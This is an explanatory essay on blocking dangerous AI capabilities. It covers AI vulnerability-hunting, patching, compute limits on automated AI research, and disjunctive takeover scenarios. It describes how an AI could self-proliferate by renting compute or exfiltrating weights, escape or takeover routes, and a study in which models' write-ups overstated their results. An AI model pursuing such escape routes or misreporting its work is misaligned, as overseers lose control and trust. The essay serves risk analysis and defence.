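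Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public record, compared with 629 on its dashboard. VulnCheck had separately traced to Anthropic 442 entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. Attackers were known to have exploited only two of these.

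VulnCheck treats the low number of attacks as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that the fixes came in time, or that few attackers had a model good enough to use the flaws. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of attacks alone, and that number leaves out attacks nobody has noticed.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In the 2025 final of an earlier competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 without human help. This suggests AI can speed up writing fixes as well as finding flaws, though maintainers of real software still have to check that a fix doesn't break anything.

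#### Whether the new model made the difference

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw in an attack. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

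The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws just because they searched more. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

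If older and cheaper models can find many of the same flaws, organisations can start fixing their software without access to the most restricted model. But attackers can use those models too, so restricting Mythos Preview mainly denied them its ability to exploit flaws.

The restriction may not have given defenders much of an adaptation buffer, the time they have before a capability becomes widely available. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a comparable model. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A later version of Mythos Preview did much better, so the gap was wider than it first looked, but the buffer was still probably shorter than Anthropic had planned for.

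#### How many flaws are enough

An attacker may need only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. The attacker will almost certainly find at least one. If the defender fixes 90 of them, ten are left, and the attacker's chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

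So fixing 90 of the 100 flaws still leaves the attacker with a 65% chance of getting in. To bring that down to 10%, the defender has to fix 99.

This calculation assumes that the attacker and the defender search independently. If they use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so the defender will already have fixed much of what the attacker finds. There is some evidence of this overlap. VulnCheck found that the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to about 1,670 in November. Anthropic also reports that different models increasingly find the same flaws.

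Overlap helps only if the defender fixes the flaw first, because a flaw that one model has found is now unlikely to stay secret. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company would normally wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing a serious flaw. A shorter deadline pressures maintainers to act, but if they miss it, attackers can read about a flaw that still has no fix.

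Many attacks also need several flaws in a row, so a defender can stop them by fixing any one of those flaws. For example, an attacker might use one flaw to run a program on a machine and another to gain control of it. But some of Anthropic's partners found that Mythos Preview was good at combining minor flaws into a serious attack, so defenders can't safely ignore the minor ones.

### Getting fixes onto every machine

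A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainers have released a patch, even if many users haven't installed it.

Releasing a fix can increase the danger for users who haven't installed it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, which reveals the flaw without their having to find it themselves. They then only need to exploit it on machines that still run the old version, and exploitation is the skill where Epoch AI found the clearest improvement.

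The 2017 WannaCry attack worked this way. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier, but WannaCry, which didn't use AI, still spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals.

Owners are often slow to install fixes even when they know that a flaw is dangerous. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix became available to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to exploit. The National Cyber Security Centre now recommends installing fixes within hours. Under its new policy, Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a fix comes out. At Verizon's rate, more than half of such flaws would still be unfixed by then.

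Owners can have good reasons to delay updates. A hospital may need to check that an update won't interfere with its medical equipment, and a power station can't restart its control system whenever a new fix comes out. Critical infrastructure is where a successful attack could do the most harm, but Anthropic acknowledges that flaws there can't always be fixed within its new deadlines.

Some protections work without fixing any particular flaw. An organisation can require a second proof of identity at login, turn off features it doesn't use, and keep records that help staff notice an intruder. If an attacker gets into an office computer through an unknown flaw, these measures may keep them away from the machines that control the power supply. The models still got through Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls than the earlier ranges, but it had no staff to respond.

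### Removing whole classes of flaw

Repairing flaws one by one leaves the attacker free to look for the next one. Programmers can instead change how they write software so that some kinds of flaw can't occur.

Memory errors are the best example. A program might write past the end of the memory it has set aside for some data, or keep using memory after giving it up. An attacker can sometimes use such a mistake to make the program run the attacker's instructions. The older languages C and C++ allow these mistakes, while newer ones such as Rust prevent most of them automatically.

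Using safer programming languages could remove a large share of the flaws that AI finds. Of the 95 flaws with CVE entries that Anthropic's dashboard listed in early November, about two-thirds were memory errors. The list isn't a random sample of all software, but memory errors also made up 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019. That share fell to 24% in 2024 as Google wrote more of its new Android code in safer languages.

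A safer language doesn't protect old code until someone rewrites it, and billions of lines of old code are still in use. It also doesn't prevent logic errors. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites. The attacker could then have made a fake bank site look genuine. The library accepted certificates it should have rejected, and programmers can make that mistake in any language.

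Formal proof can rule out errors of logic too. Programmers write a precise specification of what the software must and must not do, and prove mathematically that the code always follows it. In 2009, researchers did this for seL4, the small core of an operating system. seL4 had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but the project took about 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce the work such proofs require.

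A proof shows only that software meets its specification. If the specification doesn't forbid something harmful, the software may do it and the proof will still hold. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the hardware, and a proven program can run alongside others that nobody has checked. Even perfect software doesn't stop an attacker from logging in with a password that an employee gave to a convincing caller.

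These methods come closer to blocking the lower-tier capability than individual fixes do, since no AI, however capable, can exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. Their main weakness is that they spread slowly.

### Whether the higher-tier capabilities need hacking

Even perfectly secure software would block only the dangerous capabilities that depend on breaking into it. Self-proliferation depends on it least.

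RepliBench (2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-proliferation into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, copying them onto new computers, and keeping the copies running for a long time. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models could already rent machines from cloud companies but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

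None of the four parts always requires hacking. An AI with money could rent cloud computers, buy graphics chips from a shop, or sign a contract with a small supplier instead of stealing someone's login details for a cloud account. An AI built on an openly published model wouldn't have to steal its weights, so it could start a copy without exploiting any security flaws.

Hacking, if that includes stealing passwords, is therefore a prerequisite for self-proliferation only on computers whose owners haven't agreed to it. Securing software would still be useful because it would force the AI to find money or an accomplice, and either could attract attention. To stop the AI from renting computers as well, cloud companies would have to check who their customers are. That may be more practical than securing every computer in the world, since the largest models need expensive chips that relatively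 few companies rent out. The checks would do less to contain smaller models, which can run on a good home computer.

Even securing 99% of suitable machines may not stop an AI that needs only one, though it would limit an AI that needs many.

Theft of model weights is different because the thief wants particular files. Only the developer and perhaps a few partners hold a private model's weights, so a small number of well-funded organisations control nearly every target. They can fix their own software quickly, without waiting for millions of users to update. Secure software could therefore make a large difference. But an employee with access, or a model that uses the weights in its normal work, could still copy them, so the developer also has to limit what its staff and models can access.

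Attacks on infrastructure also have particular targets, so a power company gains from securing its own systems even if other companies do nothing. But it may depend on old equipment that is hard to update. Attackers can also trick or bribe an employee, or damage equipment physically. Removing software flaws would make remote attacks harder, especially on many sites at once, but attackers could still cause a power cut in other ways.

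### Defences outside the model

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case for hardening in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, in the systems an attacker would have to get through.

Their reason is that harmful requests often can't be distinguished from harmless ones by the model. In their example, someone asks for a persuasive email. The same text could be an advertisement or part of a fraud, and the model isn't given the recipient or the sender's plans. An email filter has more information because it can check where the message came from and where its links lead. Browsers, operating systems and staff training can then stop some of what gets past the filter.

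Hacking requests raise the same problem, because a person who asks a model to find flaws in a program may be its maintainer or a criminal. If the model always refuses, the maintainer loses a useful tool, while the criminal can switch to a model without that restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to use AI to search their own systems for flaws, as Project Glasswing's partners did, and the results at Mozilla support their view.

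The main reply is that downstream defences may arrive too late, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence partly supports this. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, often over decades, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took around 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because they had to reorganise how they worked. If hospitals and power companies are equally slow to replace insecure systems, attackers could have powerful AI long before the defences are ready, partly because criminal groups don't need a regulator's approval to try a new tool.

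Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that installing a fix is much easier than reorganising a factory. Firefox updates itself, so most of its users received Mozilla's repairs without learning anything about AI. Attackers also have to do more than break in. A gang that locks a company's files, for instance, still has to collect the ransom without getting caught.

Which side is right depends on the kind of system. The case for downstream defence is strong for browsers and cloud services, which can change within days, but much weaker for hospital equipment that no longer receives updates. People who put their hopes in defensive technology, such as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, need to explain how they would protect such equipment.

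Limits on the models could give the slower organisations more time, even if those limits eventually fail. Developers can check who uses their most capable hacking models and watch for signs of an attack. The models tested on Zero Energy had their safeguards switched off, so the test doesn't show how much the safeguards would have helped. Safeguards will help less once comparable open models exist. If open models stay four to eight months behind the best private ones, anyone could have a model able to solve Zero Energy by the summer of 2027. To be ready by then, a hospital that needs two years to replace its equipment would have had to start long before.

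## Automated AI research: restricting the step before superintelligence

To stop automated AI research from leading to superintelligence, defenders have to restrict the research itself or the resources it needs. They can protect a hospital from an AI hacker by changing the hospital's software, but they have nothing similar to change when an AI company uses AI to build better AI, because the company permits the work and runs it on its own computers.

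The lower-tier capability here is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. The higher-tier one is superintelligence.

### The feedback loop

AI researchers spend much of their time looking for better algorithms for training and running models. A better algorithm lets a company train a stronger model, or run more copies of an existing one, on the same chips. Once models can do AI research, the extra copies can look for further improvements.

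Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling in the quality of the algorithms also doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers will finish it in three-quarters of the time. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take 9 and the third a little under 7. In theory, the company would get through any number of doublings in less than 48 months. But if each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second would take 18 months and the third 27, and progress would keep slowing.

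The loop already exists on a small scale. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut language model training time by 1%.

### Whether superintelligence needs automated research

The US bill to ban superintelligence lists automated research as a precursor, but that doesn't show that superintelligence requires it. Progress so far suggests that people can get a long way without it. When Whitfill and Wu studied AI companies from 2014 to 2024, they assumed that people had done all the research, which they considered safe to assume up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. In those years, researchers went from building systems that could barely hold a conversation to building ones that could solve hard exam questions.

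Human researchers might still get stuck before they reach superintelligence. Ideas may get harder to find, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. But a shortage of researchers would only slow progress, unless some of the necessary ideas are beyond human ability, and nobody knows whether any are.

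There are probably at least two routes to superintelligence, and blocking automated research closes the faster one. Automated research may therefore be a prerequisite only for reaching superintelligence within a few years. Suppose human researchers would need 20 years, and AI would make the work ten times as fast. Blocking automated research would then delay superintelligence from year 2 to year 20. That delay would be very valuable to someone who wants time for safety research, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to prevent superintelligence permanently.

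### How much of the research AI can already do

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could carry out a research project from start to finish. The models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

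One invention is a small sample, so 15% doesn't measure how much AI research a model can do. METR used a wider range of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

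AI models do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for good results. This works well when a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

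AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, from fairly vague instructions. In June, Anthropic said that people were making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research, but that no AI had yet designed its own successor without human help.

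#### How much faster research has become

After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

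The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and Lorica notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

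An estimate from earlier in 2026 was much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for overall AI progress. Engineering is only part of the labour in research, which also needs computing power for experiments.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has probably reached the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this extrapolation naive. Even if superintelligence takes several times as long, defenders who want to block automated research before it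 exists have little time left.

### Computing power as the input to control

Researchers can work on an algorithm anywhere, but they need chips to test it. Advanced AI chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and a leading developer uses many thousands. Governments could therefore track chips much more easily than ideas. If automated research can't get far without more computing power, governments could restrain it by limiting how much developers can use, without having to judge what each model can do.

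This works only if extra AI researchers can't make up for missing compute. A bakery with one oven can't bake a hundred times as much bread by hiring a hundred times as many bakers. AI research may be similar, because testing ideas requires chips. But the extra researchers could choose their experiments more carefully or learn from smaller ones.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It appears as σ in a standard formula for output, called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

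F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *F* is research output, *K* is compute, *L* is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal (γ = 0.5) and compute stays fixed at 1. Output is 1 when labour is also 1. Labour then rises to 100.

If σ = 0.5, the exponents inside and outside the brackets are both −1, so:

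F = 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/100) = 1 / 0.505 ≈ 2

If σ = 2, the inner exponent is ½ and the outer one is 2, so:

F = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)² = 5.5² ≈ 30

A hundred times as much labour therefore doubles output in one case and multiplies it by 30 in the other. The gap grows as more labour arrives:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with labour at 10 | Output with labour at 100 | Output with labour at 10,000 |
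|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, adding labour cannot raise output past a certain ceiling, but that ceiling can be very high. With equal weights, it is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 512 when σ is 0.9. A defender who relies on the compute bottleneck therefore needs σ to be well below 1.

#### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compared how much compute each company used per employee with how expensive employees were relative to compute. If a company switches heavily towards compute when it gets cheaper, compute and employees are good substitutes.

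The first version of their model uses raw research compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises about sixfold. Labour and compute would then be easy to substitute for each other, and limiting compute would do little to hold back a large workforce of AI researchers.

The second version counts experiments instead. Experiments at close to full scale need more compute as the best models get bigger. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide a company's research compute by the compute it uses for training, which gives the number of full-scale experiments it could run. They also allow for learning from smaller experiments. The resulting elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers without more experiments would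 produce no extra progress.

The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the size of the experiments grew. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a larger share of their money on it, which looks as if they were substituting compute for staff. But the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages, and companies spent a larger share on experiments anyway, which suggests they couldn't replace the experiments with staff.

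Each version has a serious weakness. Adding training compute to the analysis completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the raw-compute version were right. The experiments version lacks data. Whitfill and Wu had only one news report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, so they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

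They also repeated the analysis with different data:

| Data | Elasticity using raw compute | Elasticity using full-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones. That's true of the experiments version, but one of the raw-compute estimates falls below 1, the threshold that matters for an intelligence explosion.

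#### What the elasticity means for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu's model of the feedback loop is:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *F* is research output from the CES formula, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the search for the next improvement, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work.

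If σ is above 1, *F* keeps growing as better algorithms supply more AI researchers, and progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu think this is possible, though the evidence is mixed. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, *F* approaches its ceiling, and an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. If φ were that high, a constant number of human researchers could eventually cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

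Later work has added other possible bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training the final model. A shortage of any of these could slow the loop, as could a shortage of human labour if AI can do only some of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on human labour. In its model, research consists of tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress until better AI takes them over. The model omits bottlenecks in compute for experiments and training by design.

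METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year, which is some evidence against a very low elasticity. But Anthropic's compute wasn't fixed during that time, so the finding doesn't show what would happen under a strict compute limit.

### Limits on training compute

The simplest limit would cap the number of operations used to train a model. But better algorithms get more out of each operation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of the number of operations had typically been too high.

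Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, after two years a developer under a fixed compute cap could do what would have taken 36 times as much compute at the start. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives a factor of nine. Regulators could lower the cap each year to compensate, but they would have to guess by how much, and a sudden discovery could raise efficiency faster than they expected.

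Neither figure is certain to hold under a strict limit. Developers found these improvements while their compute was growing quickly, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If experiments are hard to replace, a limit on research compute would also slow the discovery of better algorithms.

A cap on the size of each training run could loosen a bottleneck on automated AI research, which is the number of full-scale experiments a company can run. In the experiments version of Whitfill and Wu's model, that number is the company's research compute divided by its training compute. If a cap makes the largest training runs ten times smaller, each full-scale experiment also needs a tenth of the compute, so the company can run ten times as many on the same chips. To keep the bottleneck in place, regulators would have to limit total research compute as well.

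#### Gains after pretraining

A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, in a stage called pretraining. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act, according to Epoch AI. Since then, companies have relied much more on other methods, such as training on text that another model wrote, and rules about compute often leave out the compute these methods use.

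Post-training can make a model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's data that, apart from one larger model, almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. A cap on pretraining alone would have missed most of that progress.

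A cap on compute could count every stage of training. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ operations already includes reinforcement learning. But a finished model can also do better by spending more time on each problem, which a cap on training doesn't limit.

#### Other things to limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor them well enough. Unlike a cap on operations, this limit doesn't get looser when pretraining becomes more efficient, because a better method reaches the limit with fewer operations.

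The data OpenAI published with the proposal also suggest that pretraining has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The measurements come from a small, fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz reports one researcher's concern that the sudden change might be an artefact.

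Kaplan welcomed the data but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In Lorica's summary, companies at the limit would have a reason to use more reinforcement learning, although it has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then move quickly once the limit rose.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the research directly. Companies would record what they use their chips for and cut the share that goes to improving capabilities. In one example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Unlike a cap on single training runs, this limit also covers small experiments. But it depends on companies labelling their work honestly. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand cheating, but they estimate that stronger audits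 could keep the error to about 6%.

This proposal would help most if research really needs compute. If Whitfill and Wu's first estimate is closer to the truth, a company could make up for much of the lost compute with more automated researchers. Those researchers would also run on chips, so auditors would have to count those chips as research compute.

### Why a halt would restrict research too

Some people want to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. It preferred an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, followed by an international halt. MIRI rated the risks of losing control, misuse and war as low under this plan, but acknowledged that it would be hard to implement, would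 delay the benefits of AI, and wasn't a complete strategy.

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have drafted an agreement for such a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Only monitored facilities could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. Sixteen of these powerful Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

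The upper limit is a hundred times lower than the 10²⁶ operations Kaplan mentioned. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, then in about two years and seven months a model that stays within the limit could match one that takes 10²⁶ operations today. At threefold a year, it would take a little over four years. A halt that could last for decades therefore can't rely on compute limits alone.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research as well. First, steady progress would make ever smaller groups of chips dangerous. To keep the same control over capabilities, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall within two years to about two if progress were threefold a year, and to less than one if it were sixfold. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. Second, progress can come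 in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Third, researchers might find a different way to build AI that needs far less compute.

Better algorithms and more compute are partly alternatives in the AND/OR graph, so limiting only one leaves the other available. The restriction on research would cover human researchers as well as AI, so it would also address the slower route to superintelligence.

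#### Objections to restricting research

Research is harder to inspect than chips, because a data centre needs a lot of electricity, while someone can work out a better training method on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. These checks could catch someone who uses a discovery in a monitored facility, but not someone who saves it for later.

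The restriction could also stop useful work. Scher and colleagues want to allow AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars, and expect little harm to research outside AI, but they accept that the ban might have to be fairly broad within AI research. A method that makes a driving system cheaper to train may also work for a general model, so officials would often have to decide what a piece of research could lead to.

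Blocking automated AI research has a real drawback, because the skills it restricts could also help make AI safe. Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI could soon do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the safety problem, and that people may not be able to trust the systems that can. They call relying on this plan an irresponsible gamble.

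Governments could abuse the powers the agreement would give them, such as tracking researchers and centralising chips. Scher and colleagues concede this but consider the alternative worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up in charge of it. This argument is convincing only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive without a halt, since anyone who doubts that would be accepting the surveillance for much less benefit.

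The agreement also needs almost every country to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might catch up within a couple of years. The researchers acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree.

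The low compute figures for Anthropic's models make enforcement look even harder. backslashN argues that they are bad for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because groups with much less compute than the leading companies may soon be able to build dangerous models. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the most powerful ones may have used more compute.

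Automated research would also undermine the plan's inspections. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce the ban partly because so few people can do this research. Once AI can do it, anyone with a good enough model and some chips could do it too, and inspectors would have to monitor the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues recognise that this would be more invasive, and they want the halt to begin before AI can do much of the research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this stage has already begun.

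## Several routes to the same capability

People could reach superintelligence through human research or automated research, so a ban on only one would leave the other open. Most dangerous outcomes also have several routes to them, so closing one may only change which route an attacker takes.

Kaj Sotala made this objection in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. Risks are disjunctive when any one of several possible events would be enough for disaster. In a summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala complains that most discussion had followed a single story, in which researchers build a generally intelligent AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. People who plan around this story may miss the alternatives, and critics can fairly reply that a story with so many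 specific details is unlikely to come true.

A set of alternative scenarios is harder to dismiss than a single one. If ten independent scenarios each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 40%. But real scenarios are rarely independent, and two entries on a list may be versions of the same one, so a long list isn't by itself evidence of a high risk.

Some of Sotala's alternatives don't involve superintelligence. An AI could be mediocre at most things and still be dangerous if it had certain "crucial capabilities". Sotala discusses biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and expects there are others. How good the AI would have to be depends on the world's defences and on what the AI already controls, since even someone of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear arsenal. Governments could therefore block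 automated AI research and still face a catastrophe from an AI that was only good at hacking.

There are also several ways an AI could get free or take charge, and perfect containment would stop only escape. Work on containment usually assumes that the AI has to escape from a developer who wants to keep it confined. But the owner might release it to keep up with competitors, to commit a crime, or because they are confident it is safe. Some people might release an AI because they think it deserves freedom, or because they are dying and hope it can save them. An AI could even be in charge while still confined. Sotala imagines one that officially only advises a company, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

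### The single domain theorem

Otto Barten and Sammy Martin raise this objection in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), in which they ask whether AI systems that obey their owners could protect the world from hostile ones. They recommend several imperfect layers of defence, known as the Swiss cheese model because each slice covers the holes in the others. But according to their "single domain theorem", "offense breaks defense in its entirety" if an attacker can win in a single domain and winning there is enough for a takeover.

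The theorem is true only because of how its terms are defined. A domain counts as "sufficient for takeover" if winning in it means taking over, so the conclusion repeats the assumption. Whether any such domain exists is a separate, empirical question.

The theorem is still useful as a warning about the Swiss cheese model. Layers make up for each other's failures only if an attacker has to pass through all of them. Suppose three defences each fail independently 10% of the time. As layers on one route, they let through only 0.1% of attacks. If they protect three separate domains, an attacker who tries all three gets through at least one 27% of the time. Better email filters do nothing to stop an engineered virus, so a defender who counts email filters and biosecurity measures as layers of one defence will be far too confident.

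The remaining questions are which domains are sufficient by themselves and how well defenders can protect them. Barten and Martin suggest that making an extremely deadly bioweapon might be sufficient. They rate biology as strongly favouring the attacker and hacking as moderately so, but call these ratings speculative. Some of the domains they list, such as long-term planning, don't look sufficient alone, because someone still has to carry out the plan.

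Their main example also spans more than one domain. An AI escapes from its training environment, convinces a person to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again. Better security at the developer or keeping the weapon off any network could prevent this.

### Every route is also a chain

One possible reply to the objection is that an attacker has to complete every step of whichever route they choose, so the defender needs to block only one step in each route.

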